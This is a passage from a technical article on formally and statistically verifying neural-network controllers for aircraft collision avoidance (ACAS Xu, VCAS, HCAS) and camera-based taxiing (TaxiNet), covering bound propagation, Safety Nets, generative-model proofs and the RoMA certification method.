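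*EP 1250648 B1*, a patent from the same field, shows how such a method can cover the gaps between grid points by limiting how fast the network's output can change, with the same kind of bound L used for the VCAS grid. Suppose the network's error is at most 20 kilograms at every grid point, the points are 10 units apart on one sensor's scale, and the error can change by at most 2 kilograms per unit. No reading is more than 5 units from a grid point, so the error is at most 30 kilograms everywhere. The bound works better here than for collision avoidance because an estimate of fuel mass changes smoothly, while an advisory can jump from "climb" to "descend".

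The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculated the time for a coarse grid with 20 intervals per input, at 20 million evaluations a second:

| Inputs | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 million | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | Just under 10 days |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | More than 400 billion years |

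*Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (Zakrzewski, 2004) proposed instead testing the network at random points and accepting it only if none of them failed. Under this zero-failure rule, the number of points needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Showing that the network exceeds its error limit in less than a millionth of cases, with a one-in-a-million risk of a wrong conclusion, took 13.8 million points. That is not much more than the 1 to 10 million grid points typical for a fuel gauge. Zakrzewski concluded that the method was a viable alternative on the computers of the time, but a regulator would have to accept a statistical result in place of the older method's guarantee.

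### How a verifier works

A *neural-network verifier* is a program that proves a statement about a network's output for every input in a given range, or finds an input for which the statement is false. Most verifiers deal with *ReLU* networks. Each neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Take an invented network with one input x, the intruder's height above our aircraft in hundreds of feet, and two neurons:

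- a = ReLU(x)
- b = ReLU(−x).

The score for "clear of conflict" is a + b, and the score for an alert is always 1.5. The network outputs the one with the higher score. To prove that it always alerts when the intruder is within 100 feet of our height, we must show that a + b stays below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1.

The simplest method is *bound propagation*, which calculates a range for each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs, as in the check of whole grid cells. If x is between −1 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This proves nothing, because 2 is more than 1.5. The range is too wide because the calculation allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, which would require the intruder to be both 100 feet above us and 100 feet below.

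A *case split* removes this error. If x is zero or more, neuron a is on and b is off, so the score is x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, a is off and b is on, so the score is −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every height, so the network always alerts within 100 feet.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between x = −1 and x = 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values, so

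a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add these, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. Straight lines work better than ranges here because they keep track of how each neuron depends on x. In networks with several layers, the lines leave slack that builds up from layer to layer. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, reduce this slack by using dependencies between neurons and tighter ranges for each neuron. Many verifiers combine the two ideas in a method called *branch and bound*, which calculates bounds first and splits the problem only where the bounds are inconclusive.

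An ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 neurons, each either on or off, has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of them never occur. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, counted those that do occur in one such network with five inputs. They found 39,835, each corresponding to a region of the input space, and listing them all took 8 seconds on a 64-core processor. Inside each region the network is linear, so its highest and lowest outputs there are at the region's corners.

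Having few inputs keeps the number of regions down. For networks with random weights, the expected number grows roughly as mᵖ/p!, where m is the number of neurons and p the number of inputs. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the number of regions by about 32 with five inputs and by about a million with twenty.

### From single decisions to whole encounters

Reluplex, released in 2017, was the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks. It combines case splits with a search for values that satisfy all the network's equations. Researchers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, including that the network always alerts when an intruder is directly ahead. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

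Properties like these concern one decision at a time. A network could alert every time an intruder is directly ahead and still cause a collision by advising a left turn, then a right turn, then a left turn again. Engineers have to include the aircraft's motion in the proof to rule out such sequences.

Julian and Kochenderfer did so in 2019 for the networks they had trained on VCAS and on its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS (HCAS). They divided the input space into small cells and used a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. From these advisories and a range of possible accelerations for both aircraft, they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated this step through the encounter. If no sequence of cells leads to an NMAC, the closed loop is safe under those assumptions.

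The proof depends heavily on the range of accelerations. Katz and colleagues point out that if engineers widen this range, some combination of movements will probably lead to an NMAC. The method then reports the system as unsafe, however improbable that combination is.

Closed-loop analysis also revealed that an early neural version of ACAS Xu was unsafe, as Bak and Tran found in 2022. Researchers had been demonstrating verifiers on these networks since Reluplex, so the list of reasonable-looking properties they checked was not an adequate specification.

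### What verifiers can handle now

Verifying single decisions of the ACAS Xu networks has become routine. The engineering software company MathWorks has included it as a worked example in its documentation since its first release of 2026, under the title *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. α,β-CROWN is a leading verifier, and VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the tools on comparable hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the next round again aimed to compare the tools' speed and the size of problem they can handle.

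Yarbrough and colleagues' results give an idea of the current limits. Their program took under 16 minutes to list the 6.4 million regions of a network with eight inputs and 512 neurons, the most regions of any network they tried. Two competing programs had not finished after an hour.

They also proved that some closed loops are stable, meaning that the system always settles back to its resting point. The proof needs a function, similar to a barrier certificate, that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every path. They trained a second network as this function and checked it region by region. This took 11 seconds for a pendulum whose controller has two layers of six neurons, and 53 minutes for a two-jointed arm with four state variables, whose controller has four layers of 64 neurons. The proof for the arm covers only starts with the joints within 22.5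 degrees of the resting position.

Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for aircraft collision avoidance in which no tool both handled large problems and always reached an answer. Engineers either verify small networks completely or accept looser bounds for larger ones.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

Katz and colleagues calculated a probability of failure for the closed loop instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They studied nine VCAS networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network has five layers of 25 neurons. Their method combines a verifier with probabilistic model checking, the backward calculation of failure probabilities described earlier.

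The program starts with a single cell that covers the whole input space. The verifier ReluVal determines which advisories the network might give in the cell. If there is more than one, the program splits the cell and checks the parts, repeating until each part has only one possible advisory or reaches a minimum size. This produces large cells where the advisory is constant and small ones along the boundaries between advisories.

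Before it calls the verifier, the program runs the network at the corners of the cell. If two corners give different advisories, the cell needs splitting, and the corners show in which direction. Covering the input space this way took 11 minutes. Splitting every undecided cell in all directions took 42 minutes, and a uniform grid of the smallest cells would have taken an estimated four and a half hours.

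The program then calculates a failure bound P for each cell, working backwards from the NMACs. Two things are uncertain. A cell may have several possible advisories, and after one second the aircraft may be in any of several cells, depending on where in the first cell they started. The program assumes the worst in both cases:

P(c) = max over advisories a of Σ pᵢ × (the highest P among the cells that outcome i can reach),

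where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as a particular acceleration.

Suppose the network might advise "climb" or "do not descend" in a cell, and that each has three outcomes. These are the highest bounds among the cells that each outcome can reach:

| Advisory | Outcome with probability 0.5 | Outcome with probability 0.3 | Outcome with probability 0.2 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
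| Climb | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.073 |
| Do not descend | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.090 |

The cell's bound is 0.090, so the true probability is no higher than that if the model of the aircraft's motion is right.

These worst-case assumptions accumulate over 40 seconds and can make the bound useless. Katz and colleagues therefore also split a cell during the calculation if the cells reachable from it have very different bounds. They tested this on a reduced problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. The table gives the highest bound for any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

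| Difference in bounds that triggers a split | Cells | Computing time | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further splitting | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 4 minutes | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, also applied to differences between advisories | 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

Without the extra splitting, the upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is 100%. Almost all of the improvement comes from splitting cells whose next states differ in risk, rather than from determining the network's advisories more precisely.

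The calculation for the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The highest bound was 0.0605, which occurs when our aircraft is descending at almost 100 feet per second and the intruder is about 660 feet below, descending at about 78 feet per second. If both aircraft start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

A 6% chance of an NMAC is very high for a safety system, but most of it probably isn't due to the network. The same calculation for the original table gave only slightly lower probabilities, and so did 1,000 random simulations from each of various starting points. The model is harsh, with pilots who follow each advisory a second late and, after an alert, accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used gentler assumptions and vertical rates of at most 2,500 feet per minute, and found a maximum probability nearly 90 times lower for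 an early ACAS X table.

The figure is also a maximum over all starting states, while a failure rate is an average over real encounters. If one dangerous encounter occurs every 100,000 flight hours, as in the earlier example, a bound of 0.0605 gives a rate of at most 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 600 times the target of 10⁻⁹. Engineers could reduce this bound by weighting each cell by how often the encounter model produces it, since few aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute. The result would still depend on the model's assumptions about pilots and on the network receiving the state without sensor errors.

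Early in the project, the calculation also exposed an error in the input limits used to generate the networks. The researchers say they might otherwise have overlooked it.

### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, avoid having to prove anything about the network. They run it at every grid point, compare its advisory with the table's, and store each disagreement in a second, smaller table of exceptions. They call the combination of network and exceptions a *Safety Net*. In flight, the system

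1. rounds the current state to the nearest grid point
2. looks for that point in the table of exceptions and, if it is there, issues the stored advisory
3. otherwise runs the network and issues its advisory.

They built one Safety Net for VCAS and one for HCAS, which advises weak or strong turns to the left or right. The inputs to HCAS are the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. Both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. HCAS has 53,792 grid points for each of 40 combinations of time and previous advisory, about 2.2 million in total. Each combination has its own network. VCAS has 36.5 million points, divided among nine networks.

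The researchers wanted the networks to memorise their training examples, so they trained them on every grid point and tested them on the same points. Engineers normally test a network on unseen data to find out whether it has learned a general rule or only memorised examples. These networks don't need to generalise, because the system rounds every state to a grid point, so they never receive an input in flight that they didn't meet in training.

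They also simplified the task by training the networks to select the best advisory without reproducing the scores of the others. This cut the typical error rate of smaller networks at least tenfold. Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
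| Exceptions, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

(A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.) ACAS X issues one advisory a second, so speed is not a problem.

The final average share of exceptions is unexpectedly higher for VCAS than for HCAS. In the design study, the typical VCAS network left a share ten to a hundred times smaller than the typical HCAS network did. If both results are correct, a few of the nine VCAS networks probably cause most of the exceptions, and improving those few would shrink the system considerably.

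### Is the network worth having?

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes needed for an ACAS X table, which makes the Safety Nets about 860 times smaller for HCAS and 18 times smaller for VCAS. But that table stores the scores ACAS X needs to interpolate between grid points, while a Safety Net stores no scores and does not interpolate. The fair comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, which at one byte per advisory takes 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. This list contains no neural network and gives exactly the same advisories as the Safety Net, in less than half the space for HCAS and less than a sixth for VCAS.

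Each VCAS exception takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that packing each one into 17 bytes would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the plain list, but not smaller than a packed list, which would need only half a byte per entry to encode any of the nine advisories.

The network could be worth more at full scale. HCAS and VCAS are simplified, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the complete systems would have these numbers of grid points for each network:

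| | Simplified version | Full range of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (HCAS, ACAS Xu) | 53,792 | About 1.2 billion |
| Vertical (VCAS, ACAS Xa) | 4.1 million | About 130 million |

For ACAS Xu, a plain list would take 1.2 gigabytes per network. If the network were still right at 99.65% of the points, the 4.2 million exceptions would take less than 90 megabytes, at 21 bytes each (with room for the two extra speed inputs). But 40 such networks would need about 3.5 gigabytes for their exceptions alone, seven times the memory of the flight computer. A bigger grid also contains more complicated situations, so the share of exceptions could rise. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their sizes as an estimate for the certified systems.

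Checking every point would still be possible. At 20 microseconds per advisory, one desktop computer could check one network at 1.2 billion points in less than seven hours, and all 40 networks in about eleven days.

### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues state that a Safety Net guarantees 100% correct outputs over the whole discretised input space, and they use this to argue that Safety Nets satisfy several of EASA's objectives for learned systems by design. The claim is true for grid points, but it would also be true for a badly trained network, which would only need more exceptions.

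"Correct" means only that the advisory matches the table, so a Safety Net would repeat a mistake like the "do not climb" advisory that Jeannin and colleagues found in the ACAS X table.

The guarantee also provides little assurance about states between the grid points. In VCAS, the grid heights are 25 feet apart when the intruder is within 100 feet of our height, so rounding changes the height by at most 12.5 feet where precision matters most. Beyond 3,000 feet, the spacing is 1,000 feet and the error can reach 500 feet. HCAS divides its angles into steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 15,000 feet away, that can shift its assumed position sideways by almost 1,200 feet, more than twice the distance that defines an NMAC. The system corrects itself as the intruder approaches, but the early advisories may be for a different encounter from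 the real one.

The original version of the Safety Net, published by Damour and colleagues in 2021, does cover the states between the table's grid points. They divided the input space into boxes along the grid lines. A fast bound-propagation tool called DeepPoly checked whether the network's possible advisories agreed with the table throughout each box. Two slower verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, handled the boxes DeepPoly could not decide. Any box still unproven went into the table of exceptions.

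| | 2021 version | 2026 version, HCAS | 2026 version, VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check covers | Every state in 304,000 boxes | 2.2 million grid points | 36.5 million grid points |
| Time to closest approach or loss of separation | 0 seconds only | Eight values from 0 to 60 seconds | Every second from 0 to 40 |
| Aircraft speeds | One value for each aircraft | One value for both aircraft | Vertical rates up to 6,000 ft/min |
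| Share left to the network | 95.4% to 95.8% | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 122 to 218 MB | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 39 to 162 kB | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The 2021 guarantee is stronger but covers a much smaller part of an encounter. Christensen and colleagues leave checking the states in between to future work. Katz and colleagues covered the entire continuous input space of VCAS in 11 minutes, which suggests that such a check is feasible for a system of that size. Cells in which the network might give more than one advisory would then go into the table of exceptions.

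Even a check of every continuous state would cover only single decisions, not whole encounters. A Safety Net that rounds is a different controller from a table that interpolates, so the risk ratios measured for ACAS X do not carry over to it. An aircraft flying halfway between two grid points could receive one point's advisory in one second and the other's in the next. Engineers would therefore have to simulate encounters with the Safety Net itself. At 46 microseconds per advisory and one advisory a second, computing the advisories for 3 million 50-second encounters would take only about two hours on a desktop computer.

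## Neural controllers with camera images and other poorly specified inputs

Each VCAS network takes four numbers whose ranges and meanings engineers know, whereas a network that steers by camera takes thousands of pixel values that mean nothing on their own. Researchers often study this problem on TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

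### Which of the four conditions fail

Of the four conditions for supporting a failure rate by simulation, taxiing by camera clearly meets only the one about the equations of motion. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe an aircraft taxiing at v = 5 metres per second, with L = 5 metres between its front and back wheels. If p is its distance from the centreline, θ its heading error and φ the steering angle, then after a short time Δt

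new p = p + vΔt sin θ

new θ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ.

Engineers can measure the error in these equations by driving the aircraft.

Every pixel in a camera image has a value between 0 and 255, so the input space has exact bounds, but the state space doesn't. The image depends on the aircraft's position and heading, and also on the sun, clouds, rain, skid marks, worn paint and dirt on the lens. Nobody has a full list of these variables with a range for each.

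The specification "stay within 10 metres of the centreline" defines whether a taxi run succeeded, but not what the network should output for a given array of pixels. The correct output for an image is the true position of the aircraft that took it. The VCAS table has an entry for each grid state, but most possible images have no correct output because no aircraft will ever take them.

Camera images also lack a known operating distribution. Radar recordings show how often aircraft meet at a given angle and speed, but no recording can show how often each image occurs, because hardly any image occurs twice.

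The number of possible images is also enormous. Katz and colleagues used a small network that takes 8 × 16 grey pixels, which allow 256¹²⁸, or about 10³⁰⁸, different images. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 10³⁰² seconds. By comparison, VCAS has 36.5 million states. The full-size TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, which allow about 10⁵²⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images.

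Camera images are also hard to specify. A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once, and the number of random tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the input space, but the verifier needs a description of the set to check and the tester needs a distribution to draw from. Almost all of the 10³⁰⁸ possible images look like static, and nobody can write down a rule that picks out the runways. Even if a computer could run the network on every image, there would be no correct answers to compare the outputs with.

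One workaround is to take a known runway image and let every pixel vary by a small amount, which defines a set that a verifier can handle. Katz and colleagues object that such a set includes noise but not skid marks or changes in lighting.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce runway images, and treated the images it can produce as the set of plausible ones. They used a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from the training examples. The generator improves until the discriminator has difficulty doing so. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two *latent variables* that represent everything else that changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

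Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four bounded inputs, like a VCAS network. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle that any values of the latent variables could cause. The steering rule is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with p in metres, angles in degrees, and the network's estimates in place of the true values. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 2 metres off the line and pointing 5 degrees further away from it, the controller steers 3.7 degrees back.

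As in the VCAS proofs, they then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach. The controller keeps the aircraft on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. When the aircraft starts with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, the reachable cells shrink within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre. The check was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably have no time to turn.

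The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images match real ones. The training images came from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

The generator may also fail to reproduce its own training images. One version never produced a view with a centreline dash in it, so a proof based on it would not have covered those views. To detect such gaps, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance, in pixel values, from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can make. The version they used for the proof had smaller distances than the faulty one.

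But even an image close to a generated one is outside the proof. Earlier work on the same taxiing problem found sequences of pixel noise that steered the aircraft off the runway. Covering such images would require verifying a margin of noise around every generated image, which Katz and colleagues also propose as future work.

They also changed the set of images after seeing the first results. The generator often produced odd-looking pictures when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. That is sensible if no camera could take those pictures, but the decision depends on someone's judgement of what a runway can look like. The VCAS proofs required no such judgement about the inputs.

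*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) made the calculation more precise. The earlier method combined the worst steering angle in a cell with the worst heading, even when the two could not occur together. It also rounded the reachable region outwards to whole cells after every step. The new method treated the generator, the controller and the equations of motion as a single calculation, and ran it for two steps before rounding. The final region near the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240.

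They then tried a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle, using images with 24 times as many values. They divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulation found failures in 3,463 of them, which left 6,537 that might be safe.

| Steps calculated before rounding | Cells proved safe | Cells undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,537 |
| 2 | 384 | 6,153 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 3,868 |

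With one step, the method couldn't even prove that a nearly stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle was safe. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres between decisions, and a cell is 60 centimetres long. If the car starts at the edge of its cell, it enters the next one. The method then counts that whole cell as reachable, including its far edge, and repeats this reasoning from cell to cell until the car appears to hit the obstacle.

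When the controller decided 5 times a second instead of 20, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, but simulation found about 4% more unsafe cells. The slower controller is slightly worse but much easier to verify. Cai and colleagues also kept each latent variable within 0.01 of zero, so the proof may cover little variation in what the camera sees. They say wider ranges will need better methods, and that proving the controller safe with the image generator doesn't guarantee it is safe in the real world.

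### An error table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid describing images altogether. They ran the full-size TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it was wrong, and in which direction. These are the results for heading, in three classes:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
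|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A second table covers the distance from the centreline, in five classes. The two tables replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, and a model checker calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the line. This calculation does not depend on the size of the network, and for 30 steps it took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

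A two-step example shows how the errors combine. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. The controller keeps it straight if both estimates are correct, which has a probability of 0.842 × 0.675, or about 0.57. Cases where two errors cancel add about 0.04. With a probability of 0.27, the controller steers right, which leaves the aircraft right of the line and pointing right. It then steers right again with a probability of 0.037, and in this model a second right turn exceeds the 35-degree limit. The aircraft therefore turns too far right within two steps with a probability of 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. The same mistake to the left is thousands of times less likely, because the network almost always estimates the heading correctly when the aircraft points left.

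These probabilities apply to a coarse model in which a single steering command moves the aircraft into a new class. They also depend on three assumptions about the errors.

One assumption is that an error absent from the data cannot happen. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", so the model gives that error a probability of zero. By the zero-failure rule, the data support only a probability below about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but left out errors they had not observed. They also could not compute the intervals beyond four steps in two hours.

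The model also assumes that each image is drawn independently, but successive images from a moving aircraft are nearly the same. Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of images, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after ten wrong estimates in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If one stretch of taxiway in a thousand has a shadow that causes errors in all ten images, the probability is 10⁻³.

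Finally, the images have to be representative of those the aircraft will encounter, and the mix of images must not change. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's images by brightness. The network estimated the heading class correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They made a separate error table for each group and calculated the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline in 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts on the line and heading straight.

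| Light in the first 20 steps | Light in the next 20 steps | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Both mixed, as in the data set | Both mixed, as in the data set | 30.7% |

The figure for mixed images doesn't describe a bright day or a dark one, and it is the right average for an airport only if the airport has the same share of darkness as the data set. If one taxi run in ten is dark throughout and the rest are bright, the average is 0.9 × 3.0% + 0.1 × 55.1%, or about 8%.

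Engineers often don't know in which order conditions will occur, so Watson and colleagues derived a bound that holds for any order. Suppose that, from every acceptable starting distribution, each kind of scenario causes a failure with probability at most ε, and that the aircraft that survive it are again distributed acceptably. Then the failure probability over k scenarios is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

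With ε at 1% and ten scenarios, this is 9.6%. The bound applies to any sequence of bright and dark conditions, but fog and snow would each need their own error table.

Watson and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated model racing car that steers by 21 laser distance readings. As with images, nobody can list every combination of readings that a real track might produce. Starting near the middle of the track and facing forwards, the car had up to a 34% probability of failing on a circuit of four left turns and up to 7% on one of four right turns. If the simulated readings are accurate, an engineer could use this result to approve the car for clockwise tracks first.

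### Sampling the operating conditions

Random testing needs neither a description of all runway images nor access to the network's internals. A simulator samples a position, a time of day and weather conditions, renders the camera image, and runs the closed loop. It tracks the simulated aircraft's true position, so it can check the outcome. The zero-failure rule therefore applies as it does to any other controller, but only for the conditions that the simulator samples and the images it renders.

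*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) applies this approach to a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, which was developing autonomous cargo aircraft. Their safety analysis allows the network to miss the runway in one approach in 10,000. They sample operating conditions rather than pixels, and choose the test points with Bayesian safety validation, which fits a statistical model to predict where the failures are.

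For illustration, they varied only the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles, and the angle of descent. They stopped the search early, after 33 rounds, with an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. The failures suggested switching the network on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway. This would remove about 18% of the sampled situations under the distribution they assumed.

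The estimate is for a randomly chosen moment, but the limit is for a whole approach. Every approach from 4 miles out passes through the distances at which the network tends to fail, so the share of approaches with at least one failure could be much higher than the share of moments with a failure. Engineers would need to simulate complete approaches to get an estimate they could compare with the limit.

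Durand and colleagues also train the network on every runway where the aircraft is expected to land, which they call "healthy" overfitting. Christensen and colleagues similarly trained their collision-avoidance networks on every grid point. Training on every runway improves performance but doesn't make an exhaustive check possible, because a runway looks different on each approach, whereas a grid point is always the same input.

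### A condition missing from the tests

Suppose a simulator includes every condition except one, such as low sun on a wet runway, and aircraft meet that condition on 1 flight in 10,000. Tests have shown that the controller fails on fewer than 1 in a billion flights in the other conditions. If it fails with probability q in the missing condition, that condition adds 0.0001 × q to the failure probability per flight.

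| Failures in the missing condition (q) | What they add per flight | Compared with 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Every flight | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 times |
| 1 flight in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ | The same |

The condition missing from the tests accounts for most of the total failure probability unless the controller is extremely reliable in it. Showing that q, the failure probability in that condition, is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests of it without a failure. These are easy to run in a simulator once someone has thought to include the condition.

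Test flights are a poor way to discover such conditions, since engineers would need 30,000 flights for a 95% chance of encountering this one.

Engineers can estimate the chance that the next flight brings a condition not yet seen, using a method that I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing. They sort the recorded flights by condition, count the conditions that appear exactly once, and divide that count by the number of flights. If five conditions appear exactly once in 10,000 flights, the estimated chance is about 1 in 2,000. The weakness is that someone has to decide what counts as a different condition, and a network may react to a difference that people overlook.

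### Levy and Perl's statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose statistical certificates, modelled on aviation, for neural networks in general. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe but don't state an acceptable failure rate. Under their proposal, an authority would set a maximum failure probability δ and a range of disturbances ε that the system has to withstand. The developer would then show by sampling that the failure probability within that range is below δ.

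The sampling method is called RoMA, for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It starts with an image that the network classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and works as follows:

1. Generate many random disturbances of the image, none larger than ε.
2. Run the network on each one and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidences follow a normal curve, and if they don't, apply a mathematical transformation to bring them closer to one.
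4. Use the normal curve to calculate the probability that the confidence in a wrong answer exceeds a chosen threshold.

A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of the same category.

RoMA can give very small probabilities from few samples because it uses a normal curve. Suppose that in 1,000 disturbed images the confidence in a wrong answer averages 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the calculated probability is 10⁻⁹. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 samples without a failure would only support a probability below 0.3%. The much lower figure depends on the assumption that the curve stays normal far beyond the data. Hu and Seiler made a similar assumption for their drone and found more large errors than a normal curve predicts.

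RoMA does test for normality, but if the network fails on one disturbance in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 will include no failures. The data can then pass the test and give an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true probability is 10⁻⁴. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow region of failures could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

To support the method, they cite a comparison, co-written by Levy, with exact counts on small ACAS Xu networks of 300 neurons. RoMA took under 16 minutes and its results differed from the exact ones by less than 1%, while the exact method took hours, and more than a day on slightly larger problems. Another comparison used text, which is at least as hard to specify as an image. When the researchers replaced random characters to imitate typing errors, a language model's confidences often failed the normality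 test. RoMA's estimate was still close in one case, where it put the share of changes the model withstood at 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%.

That accuracy is good for failures that occur in 5% of cases, but it provides no evidence about rare ones. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a target of 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl say that RoMA cannot formally certify a system whose confidences fail the normality test.

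Their main example is an automatic emergency brake with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They divide the risk among glare, scratches on the lens and thermal noise in the sensor, and weight each by how often it occurs:

total risk ≈ Σ (share of time with disturbance i) × (failure probability under disturbance i) ≤ δ.

If glare is present 1% of the time and is allotted a third of the budget, the network's failure probability in glare can be up to 3 × 10⁻⁸. The example illustrates the procedure but includes no measured failure probability. Levy and Perl list a test on a real system as future work.

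Such a test would be hard to complete. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's bound for the average over images, and a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, testing them would take about 73,000 years, even with one disturbance per image. Exact zero-failure testing would require 4.6 billion images. The target is also per hour, while RoMA calculates a probability per disturbed image, and a camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour.

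The main objection, which would remain even with unlimited computing power, is that random disturbances of known images don't follow the distribution of images the controller meets in operation. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the range to each pixel of an 8 × 16 image typically changes the average brightness by only about 0.4%, because the noise mostly cancels out. A cloud that darkens the whole picture by 10% is more than 20 standard deviations away, so the sampling would in practice never produce it. RoMA also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so if the network misses one undisturbed pedestrian in a thousand, those misses don't count against it.

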